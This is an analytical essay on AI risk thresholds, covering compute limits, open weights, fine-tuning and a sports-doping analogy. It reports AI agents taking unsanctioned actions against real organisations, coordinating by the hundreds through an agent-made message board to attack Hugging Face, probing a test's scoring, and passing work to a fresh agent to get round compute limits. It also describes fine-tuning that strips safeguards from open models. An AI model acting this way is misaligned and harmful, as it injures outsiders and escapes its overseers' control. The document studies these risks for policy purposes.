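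The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

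The low completion rates also weaken the main result. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' behaviour suggests why expert-level test scores did not lead to laboratory results. A beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong, and the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, about a seventieth of what AISI allowed in one run of its network attack. But more tokens might not have helped, because heavier users were no better at growing cells.

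A threshold based on written biology tests may overstate the risk of a deployment open only to beginners. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial's result as a worst-case estimate. A riskier deployment would combine a newer model, better tools, and a trained biologist who could spot the model's mistakes. The most experienced biologists might need little help, so a model could add the most risk when used by someone with partial training, such as a graduate student who lacks one important skill. The trial provides no evidence about such users because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

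### Safeguards and access to real systems

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them. AISI disabled OpenAI's cyber classifiers on a pre-release version of Astra, gave the model tasks in a simulation, and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI found that Astra made these attacks without being asked more often than earlier OpenAI models did. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

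Astra looks more dangerous than Sol in AISI's tests, but Sol looks more dangerous in OpenAI's own honeypot tests and in a larger simulation. The security company Socket describes that simulation in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Monitors in the simulation flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 times for Sol.

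Astra may have completed more attacks in AISI's simulation partly because it is better at hacking, but the tests also differed in their tasks and safeguards. These results don't show how often the public version of Astra would attack a real target, because its classifiers might stop the attempt. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings.

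An agent poses more risk to outsiders when it has internet access, because it can reach real systems. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and later found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. According to a passage of AISI's technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not needed to escape. On a sealed network, the same models could have attempted the challenge without putting any outsider at risk.

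OpenAI pointed out that the incidents involving its models happened with reduced safeguards, which "did not reflect ordinary deployment". This is a fair defence of the product ordinary customers use, but a safe limit has to cover unusual deployments too. Deployments with reduced safeguards are not especially rare, since testers and Anthropic's trusted partners use models with some safeguards lifted.

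### Many copies inside one company

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a very difficult internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found one another through a message board that one agent had created. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

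OpenAI identified two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model used only internally. The internal model accounted for most of the activity. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

OpenAI's internal model caused this harm before it had any customers. A duty that begins at release, such as California's requirement to publish a report before releasing a frontier model, would have come too late. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's models also got out of internal tests and hacked into companies.

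The number of agents mattered as well. The repeated-attempts formula treats each attempt as independent, but these agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Testing a single agent could not have shown how a group would organise itself. Limiting each agent's compute was not enough to limit the group. When the agent that had created the message board began to run out of compute, it handed its work to a new agent with more.

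Large numbers also turn rare failures into frequent ones, even when agents don't cooperate. Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks amount to about one in 1,600. At that rate, a company running a million tasks a day would see about 630 serious flags daily. The rate in real use could be higher or lower, because the tasks and safeguards would differ from those in the simulation.

The incidents at OpenAI and AISI show that a thorough test of a model's capabilities can create some of the danger that a capability threshold is meant to prevent. To learn the most that a model can do, testers have to give it good tools, a large budget and few safeguards. These conditions are close to those of the most dangerous deployment.

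### Whether training compute still sets a ceiling

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) examines how extra inference compute affects laws based on training compute. In one of his examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs as well as a model trained with 10^27. He cites research by Epoch AI suggesting that multiplying inference compute by 10 can improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by 3 to 10. Four such steps would be equivalent to between 81 (3^4) and 10,000 (10^4) times more training compute, so the factor of 1,000 in Ord's example is plausible. A model trained with a tenth of the European threshold could then perform like one trained with ten times the American threshold.

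This kind of scaling takes a lot of compute, which limits how many people can use it at once. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. Most users would therefore see little change, but an attacker who needs to solve only one or two problems could use all their compute on them, which can make the worst deployment much more dangerous.

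Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, raised a similar objection to California's SB 1047 in 2024. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional, he argued that the bill would probably not have covered o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length. He concluded that the bill was becoming outdated before it could become law.

One response is to regulate how people run models as well as how developers train them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, such as checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. These mechanisms don't change the threshold itself, but they reduce the number of dangerous deployments that are possible. In the table of invented figures, a rule that reliably prevented anyone from running an agent without safeguards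 would remove the last column, so the limit could rise from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 mechanisms rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses, but that doesn't make them ready to enforce a law. They work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill and resources, and none is adequate against a powerful state that runs the model itself. Ansari's ratings also cover only commercial providers, not models that people run on their own computers. Open weights create further problems because users can also alter them. Monitoring each request also raises privacy concerns, because it reveals much more about users than monitoring a training run does. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

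Ansari still considers training compute useful for a first screening. A stronger argument for using it is that extra inference can bring out only what training has made possible. If a model's chance of solving a problem is zero, a million attempts won't help. Ord accepts much of this. He notes that current methods often reach a plateau beyond which more inference makes no difference, and that models with large training runs benefit from inference too, so they will probably remain the most capable. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord had predicted that rapid growth in inference during deployment would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. By October, he wrote only that this growth could potentially undermine such governance.

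Results from older models support the idea of a ceiling. In a study of cyber tasks with the security company Irregular, AISI observed that until recently many models had plateaued quickly because they lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. For those models, a larger budget mostly made the test more expensive. Newer models kept improving up to 100 million tokens in the network attack, so any ceiling for them is beyond what AISI tested.

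The ceiling argument gives regulators a good reason to inspect models with large training runs first. To treat the threshold as a safe limit, they would need evidence that every model below it has a ceiling too low to be dangerous, whatever tools and budget a user adds. This is hard to show because an apparent ceiling may come from the harness instead of the model. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level with the official harness. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own harness, the model solved all six levels.

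## What changes when weights can be shared and fine-tuned

A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests. If it publishes the weights instead, the training compute and the unmodified model's test scores stay the same, but the range of possible deployments becomes much wider because it includes anything people can do with a copy.

### Who controls a released model

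| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | The host sees every request | Only the person running a copy sees what it does |
| Withdrawing access | The host can close an account or switch the model off | Nobody can recall downloaded copies |
| Correcting a fault | The host updates the model once for everyone | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Keeping safeguards | The host controls the weights and the filters | Each user can remove them |

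The host of a closed model has incomplete control over its use, because it sees requests but often not what customers do with the answers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper that looks for a middle position on open weights, points out that users can also jailbreak heavily protected closed models. Conversely, many people use open models through cloud companies, which can add their own filters. Users can avoid those filters by running a private copy, but this is expensive for the largest models. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, and holding that in memory requires 13 Nvidia H100 chips.

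For that reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from people with substantial resources. But they warn that one person can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered version to many others. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models.

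Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can't take them back. Laws that rely on shutting down a model therefore have little effect on open weights. The Frontier Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would let the secretary of commerce suspend the deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Such an order might stop new downloads from the developer's website, but it wouldn't reach existing copies. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies above a certain size to be able to cut off access to their models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, notes that the bill applies only to hosted models, since open ones can't have a kill switch.

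This makes a mistake at the threshold more costly. Let p be the probability that testers missed a dangerous ability, m the damage it would cause each month, and t the number of months it stays available. Then

expected harm = p × m × t.

Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 5% and m is $20 million a month. If a host notices the problem and withdraws the model after two months, the expected harm is $2 million. If the weights are open and stay useful to attackers for two years, the expected harm is $24 million. Testers would have to reduce p to about 0.4% to bring the open model's expected harm down to $2 million. The monthly damage may also be higher for an open model, because attackers can remove its safeguards.

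The benefits of open weights are permanent too, so a researcher or a hospital can build on an open model without worrying that its developer will discontinue it. But before release, evaluators have to predict what people will do with the weights for years afterwards, including with tools that don't exist yet. A company that hosts a model without releasing its weights can retest it when better tools appear and change its decision.

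### Modification thresholds and cheap fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with the original training. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of new data, the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

An H100 running at 40% of full speed would perform this many operations in about 29 hours, although in practice the model's size would require splitting the work over several chips. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP would cost $7 million. At the same price per operation, this computation would cost about $29.

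The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies another provider's model as the provider of the modified model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

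California's vetoed SB 1047 set an even higher threshold. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| Modification threshold | FLOP | Multiple of the $29 example |
|---|---|---|
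| EU, original compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 800 |
| EU, 70-billion-parameter model known to have 15 trillion training tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | 50,000 |
| EU, original compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 80,000 |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | About 700,000 |

If fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters of the original model, the number of parameters appears in both compute totals and cancels out. The modifier then reaches the European threshold by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer, which is 5 trillion tokens of new data for a model trained on 15 trillion. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and the Commission didn't want to discourage people from adapting small ones.

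The Commission gives sensible reasons for imposing duties on very large modifications. Such modifications probably change the model noticeably, they use a lot of data that somebody should document, and the original provider can't reasonably foresee the new systemic risk. But these reasons don't show that a small modification leaves the risk unchanged. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes little compute, yet it may greatly expand what a malicious user can do.

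The European rule is a reasonable way to decide who has to do paperwork. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes an open model on X-ray images shouldn't have to document the whole model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the rule in this way, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach the threshold. But the threshold is tens of thousands of times too high as a measure of danger, and lowering it would do little against attackers, who are unlikely to comply with documentation requirements.

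Most of the responsibility therefore has to fall on the original developer before release. The European rules put it there for the most powerful models. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. Uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, even if the developer is in China or the United States. A developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU, but then a company that builds the model into a European product becomes the provider. These rules determine who is legally responsible, but they don't prevent anyone in Europe from using a copy.

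The one-third test applies only to developers other than the original provider. Orrick explains that any later fine-tuning by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses.

SB 1047 dealt with cheap fine-tuning more directly. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol explaining how they would test the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The bill would also have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm. However, because of an apparent drafting error, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative under a literal reading only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude almost every copy that matters.

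SB 53, the law that California did pass, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning and adds fine-tuning compute to the original training compute. This works well for a company that keeps improving its own model. But the fine-tuning in the $29 example would add less than a millionth of the 10^26 limit, so it would push a model over the limit only if the model was already just below it.

The law is less clear about a start-up that fine-tunes an open model another company trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition of a frontier model seems to include the original compute, but the text published by AGORA defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. The start-up is therefore probably exempt. The original developer does have a duty before release, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available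 for others to modify or copy.

### What happens to the safeguards

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse certain requests without removing the knowledge it would need to answer them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite earlier research in which fine-tuning mostly added a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remained in the model. Further training can remove the wrapper quickly. In the studies they review, fine-tuning consistently undid safeguards designed to resist it, within several hundred training steps or fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.)

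OpenAI's researchers confirmed this on gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company was about to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and it kept its general abilities. People had already published "uncensored" versions of other open models.

Users can also damage safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text, and one common type of protection quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open model for customer service may therefore weaken its safeguards without noticing. Testing the released version gives little information about the adapted copy, and even less about one altered on purpose.

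### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the release decision: whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

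OpenAI's policy allows the release of a model rated High only with adequate safeguards. An open model can't rely on safeguards that its users can remove, so for open weights a High rating is close to a ban on release.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in two fields.

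In biology, the team trained gpt-oss on specialist material and trained it to use a web browser better. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. The team compared it with a version of OpenAI's o3 that rarely refused, since OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High capability threshold. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

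In cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 practice challenges that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

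OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High. The team also found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests as the version OpenAI planned to release.

This tests the risk of open weights much better than counting how often the released version refuses, but the label "worst-case" overstates what it measures. The team lists several reasons it may have underestimated the model: small training datasets, simple tools, and no further pre-training on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed. Attackers can also wait for better tools, while the test reflects what OpenAI could do in the summer of 2025. OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was testing, although outside experts commented on the work.

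### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Another approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one on the full data and others on filtered versions. A two-stage filter first searched for documents with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. A stricter filter removed every document that the keyword search found, about 8% of the pre-training set.

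The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about weapons-relevant biology and about equally well on unrelated tests. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times longer than models with the best earlier protections. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge.

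The attack took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. If the European rule applied to a model this small, an attacker could use about 600 times as much compute before becoming a provider. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many and that an attacker who can run that many can easily run more. They suspect that good data would be harder to get than compute. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though its creators had chosen fairly harmless material. If they are right, a threshold on fine-tuning compute measures the resource that is easiest for an attacker to get.

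The filtered models had a serious weakness, however, because they could still use an answer when the team gave them a passage containing it. A model with a search tool might therefore look up what it never learned. A second protection, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped against this, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The practical danger may be smaller than it sounds, because a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that a model with no knowledge of a field may also be worse at searching for answers, but notes that nobody has tested this directly in large models.

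OpenAI got a less encouraging result when it only roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in the training data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. The two results are compatible because a model can learn a fact from half the usual number of documents but has much more trouble if nearly all of them are missing.

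Filtering probably works best for precise knowledge that appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues think it is unlikely to remove general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. Filtering also looks less promising for cybersecurity, since finding flaws in software uses the same skills as writing it. The gpt-oss results also suggest this, because general weaknesses limited the model more than a lack of specialist knowledge did, and a better general model would have fewer of those weaknesses.

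The protections are hard to compare because researchers have tested them against different attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) aims to fix this with a common set of tests, and reports results for 21 open models under nine kinds of tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the real-world effectiveness of protections for open models as a gap in the evidence. For now, a developer can use these methods to make an attack harder, but can't treat them as proof that a dangerous model is safe to publish.

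### How far open models are behind

The further the best open models lag behind the best hosted ones, the more time the world has to prepare for each new ability. Using data from 2025, Epoch AI put the gap at about one year on an index combining 39 benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues cite six to twelve months, and *TamperBench* puts it at "several months".

OpenAI made its first High designation in cybersecurity in February 2026 and its first Critical designation in September 2026. If open models trail OpenAI's by one year, they would reach the same levels in February and September 2027. If they trail by four months, they would have reached High in June 2026 and would reach Critical in January 2027.

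These dates assume that open models trail hosted ones by as much in cyber ability as they do on general benchmarks. That may be wrong, especially for open models that learned from the outputs of hosted ones. Developers may also decide not to publish their strongest models. Even a one-year gap is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or replace old software in hospitals and power stations. The gap is useful if defenders act during it, for example by using a hosted model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have an open model of similar ability.

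### The Kimi K3 dispute and marginal risk

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, made the gap a political issue in Washington. Transformer judged that K3 was still behind the leading American models but suggested that China might be catching up. It warned that because Chinese developers tend to publish their weights, dangerous abilities could spread to groups outside any government's control. It recommended tighter export controls on advanced chips and doubted that sanctions on companies that copy American models would have much effect.

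Dean Ball, the policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, argued that without a major technical breakthrough in safety, publishing the most advanced models would soon pose too severe a risk to national security. He also predicted that the Trump administration would create legal uncertainty around the use of Chinese open models. David Sacks replied that using uncertainty as a competitive weapon was unacceptable and that the leading closed-model companies wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, defended open models, arguing that a world relying on a single model would have a single point of failure.

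Most people in this dispute have something to gain. Closed companies would benefit from restrictions on open rivals, and Huang said that free AI should be good for chips, which Nvidia sells. His argument about a single point of failure has some merit, but it also applies to open models. If thousands of products depend on the same few open models, they share those models' flaws, and no central host can correct every product.

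Open weights have benefits that don't depend on anyone's commercial interests. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and some safety research requires direct access to the weights. Hospitals can keep patient data on their own computers, and communities can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Defenders can also run an open model when a hosted model blocks legitimate security work, as Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 5.5 sometimes do.

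Supporters of open release also argue that its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, is small. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, publishing another one helps them little. OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss is based on this reasoning. In its comparison, OpenAI probably overstated the difference between the altered gpt-oss and its open rivals, because it didn't fine-tune the rivals for dangerous tasks.

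But the argument can justify a long series of releases that are dangerous taken together. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on some test, a score of 80 means serious danger, and each new release scores 2 points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the tenth release reaches 80. Wallace and colleagues also warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

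SB 53 limits the use of the marginal-risk argument. When a developer assesses catastrophic risk, it can leave out information that is already public in a similar form, but only if that information comes from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a virology textbook rather than another company's chatbot.

The marginal-risk argument is also weakest for the most important releases. Attackers have no substitute for the first open model with a dangerous ability, so its marginal risk is nearly its full risk. Restrictions in one country can do little if that model comes from another. Banning a tenth model with the same ability would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful product, while attackers would keep using the other nine.

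### Stricter tests or a lower threshold

Open weights justify stricter tests before release. The developer should test a version that it has fine-tuned for dangerous tasks and equipped with good tools, because somebody else will probably make one. It should not count safeguards that users can remove, and it should leave a margin for later improvements. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious capability thresholds for open models, because safeguards and access controls can reduce some of the risk when a model is hosted. Their recommendation comes partly from a company that publishes open weights, so it is harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors.

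The case for a lower compute threshold is weaker. Publishing a model doesn't make its training compute a better measure of danger, and a much lower threshold would mainly affect universities and small companies, whose models are often far behind those already available. The one good argument for it is that a regulator's oversights are harder to correct once weights are public. A regulator that overlooks a hosted model can still inspect it later and order changes. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, but if the weights are already public, the designation comes too late to control the copies.

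A lower compute threshold for open models would therefore be reasonable if crossing it meant only a cheap screening test before release. Models that came close to the best open models in biology or cybersecurity would need the full worst-case test, while those well behind could be released after the screening. Few universities could afford the full test, which means imitating an attacker with a million-dollar budget, but few of their models would need it.

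A developer that remains unsure can host the model first and publish the weights later. A few months of real use would show how people try to misuse the model and give outside testers time to find better ways of bringing out its abilities. The delay hinders researchers who need the weights, but the developer can end it at any time, and a release can't be reversed.

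## What dose limits and bans in sport show about fixed lines

Sports authorities have argued for decades about whether to ban performance-enhancing drugs or allow them up to a safe limit. A dose changes something measurable in the athlete's body, and that change may cause harm. A limit on the dose resembles a compute threshold, while a limit on the bodily measurement is closer to a capability threshold. Cycling has tried limiting a bodily measurement, and its athletes had strong reasons to get around the limit.

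### The case for a safe limit

Most international sports follow the rules of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). According to Foddy and Savulescu's *Ethics of Performance Enhancement in Sport* (2007), WADA bans a substance if it meets at least two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it can endanger health, and its use violates the "spirit of sport".

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Bennett Foddy would replace most of this system with limits on health risk. They argued for this with Clayton in *Why we should allow performance enhancing drugs in sport* (2004). In 2006 the two put the case to a British parliamentary committee in *Why We Should Allow Performance Enhancement in Sport*.

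Their main example is haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red blood cells. Red cells carry oxygen to the muscles, so a higher haematocrit helps in endurance sports. Athletes can raise it by injecting erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone the body also makes. But too many red cells thicken the blood, which can lead to a stroke or heart failure. Savulescu and Foddy would measure every rider's haematocrit, choose a safe level such as 50%, and let everyone below it compete. In *Le Tour and Failure of Zero Tolerance*, they add that riders above the level should not compete even if their haematocrit is naturally high. An article in Medical Xpress (2015) calls this approach "physiological doping" and applies it to testosterone as well.

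They argue that a ban is hard to enforce, because testers reach only about 10 to 15% of professional athletes and many modern drugs copy natural hormones. A haematocrit test is cheap and reliable by comparison. A ban is also inconsistent, since athletes may legally sleep in a tent with thin air, which makes the body produce more EPO. In 2006 the tent and its machine cost about $7,000, while injected EPO cost about $122 a month.

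A ban encourages athletes to choose drugs that are hard to detect over drugs that are safe. *Current anti-doping policy* (Kayser, Mauron and Miah, 2007) reports that when laboratories learned to detect an injected form of the steroid nandrolone, athletes switched to oral steroids, which leave the body faster but have more side effects.

### What defenders of the ban answer

Jonathan Vaughters, a former professional cyclist, objected that the same drug affects people differently, so legal doping would reward whoever responds best to it. Foddy and Savulescu reply that athletes already benefit from inherited differences in metabolism. This is a good reply about fairness, but it doesn't address safety, because a dose that one athlete tolerates may harm another. Their better answer is to limit a measurement taken from the athlete's body instead of the dose, so that an athlete who responds strongly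 to EPO has to take less.

But haematocrit covers only one danger, so Savulescu and Foddy would also check athletes' hearts, livers, cholesterol and joints. These checks can exclude an athlete with visible damage, but they are less useful against harm that appears only after retirement.

Defenders of the ban also worry that if doping were legal and effective, athletes who would rather not take drugs might have to dope to keep up. The US President's Council on Bioethics called this "soft coercion". Foddy and Savulescu answer that elite athletes already have to accept strict diets and frequent injuries, and that a safe drug would add little to this burden. Their answer depends on the drug being safe. Demas (2026), in *Watching risk*, makes the objection more precise by arguing that an athlete with a worse coach is at a disadvantage but doesn't have to accept possibly irreversible bodily harm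 to compete.

Limits could also lead to an arms race, because athletes who all stop at the limit for one drug can still compete by adding others. Foddy and Savulescu concede that athletes try to outdo their rivals, and that "if taking more does not work, then you take more of something else". They still expect legal, safe drugs to narrow the gap between honest athletes and cheats, which would leave cheats with less to gain.

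Kayser (2018), in *Ethical Aspects of Doping and Anti-Doping*, disputes the claim that allowing doping would just improve every athlete's performance equally, at greater risk to their health. He thinks some regulated doping could make competition more varied. He recommends harm reduction, an approach from drug policy that tries to limit the damage a practice causes without requiring people to stop.

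The last objection concerns the purpose of sport. *Doping is a threat to sporting excellence* (2011) argues that each sport tests a particular balance of abilities, which doping upsets. A drug that greatly improved endurance, for instance, might make tactics less important in a bicycle race. Savulescu and Foddy agree that some aids would ruin a sport, as motorcycles would ruin the Tour de France, but point out that a cyclist on EPO still has to be strong, fit and fast. According to *Bioethics and the soft power of sport*, the philosopher Sigmund Loland thinks that arguments from health and fairness can't justify a ban without an account of what sport should represent. No medical test could settle what sport should represent, and the question has no close equivalent in AI safety.

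### Cycling's 50% rule

The International Cycling Union (UCI) introduced a haematocrit limit in January 1997, according to its own chronology (UCI, 2001). Testers took riders' blood in the morning, before the race. A man above 50% or a woman above 47% could not start and had to stay out of competition for 15 days.

The UCI's haematocrit test was officially a health measure, and a rider who failed it had not committed a doping offence. Hein Verbruggen, the UCI's president at the time, gives two reasons for this in *The Health Tests* on verbruggen.ch. Laboratories had repeatedly announced tests for EPO, but none worked well enough to use in competition. A high haematocrit could not prove doping either, because legal methods such as altitude training also raise it.

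The limit caught some riders who had done nothing wrong. Savulescu and Foddy write that 2.5% of all men are naturally above 50%. *Athlete biological passport* (2024), a review of the system that later replaced such limits, gives 3.9% of non-athlete men and 10.4% of elite male rowers as naturally above 51%. Fewer men should exceed 51% than 50%, so the 2.5% and 3.9% figures probably come from studies that used different groups or methods. In a race with 200 men, the limit would exclude five clean riders at a rate of 2.5% and about 21 at 10.4%.

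Riders could get an exception if doctors proved that their high level was natural. In 2003 the UCI barred the British rider Charles Wegelius and then cleared him. He had lost his spleen, which removes red cells from the blood, after an accident. Verbruggen quotes Australian researchers who called the UCI's decision to test "admirable" in 1997 but recommended a limit of 52% to reduce false alarms.

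The medical danger has no sharp boundary at 50%. Savulescu and Foddy write that the risk rises rapidly above 50% and is high above 56%. *Drugs of abuse and the adolescent athlete* reports that the way blood flows changes exponentially above 55%, and faster still above 60%. A limit of 50% therefore included a safety margin, but a long race could use it up. Suppose a rider measures 49% in the morning and then loses a fifth of his plasma, the liquid part of the blood, through sweating. His haematocrit is now

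49 / (49 + 0.8 × 51) ≈ 54.6%.

The morning test measured him in a safer condition than the race would put him in.

Most riders' natural levels were in the low or middle forties, so they could take EPO and still pass. The table shows how much each of four riders could gain by raising his level to exactly 50%.

| Natural haematocrit | Possible increase in red-cell share | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
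| 42% | 19% | May race |
| 46% | 9% | May race |
| 49% | 2% | May race |
| 51% | None | Barred unless doctors prove the level is natural |

Some riders checked their own haematocrit with a centrifuge. If it was too high, they could dilute their blood with saline solution before the test. A rider with five litres of blood and a haematocrit of 55% would need about half a litre of saline to get down to 50%. Canadian Cycling Magazine reports that dopers treated the limit as permission to use EPO, and that riders with a naturally low haematocrit got the biggest boost.

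The rule probably did some good for riders' health, because they could no longer start a race with extremely thick blood. The number of lives it saved is much harder to estimate. Savulescu and Foddy cite twenty cyclists who died of sudden heart problems in the four years after EPO became available in Europe. Verbruggen replies that nobody has shown that EPO caused any of these deaths, and that investigations of the Dutch cases found only heart failure of unknown origin or no cause at all.

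The rule was much less effective against doping. Verbruggen defends it as an interim measure whose results also helped the UCI choose which riders to test for drugs. He has his own record to protect, and riders who say the rule encouraged them to dope have a reason to blame it. The incentive to dope is clear without either side's testimony, because a rider at 42% had a lot to gain and little chance of exclusion if he measured his level carefully. The UCI had intended the 50% line to bar riders above it and to trigger closer testing, but many riders treated it as a safe limit.

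### The testosterone ratio and a missing gene

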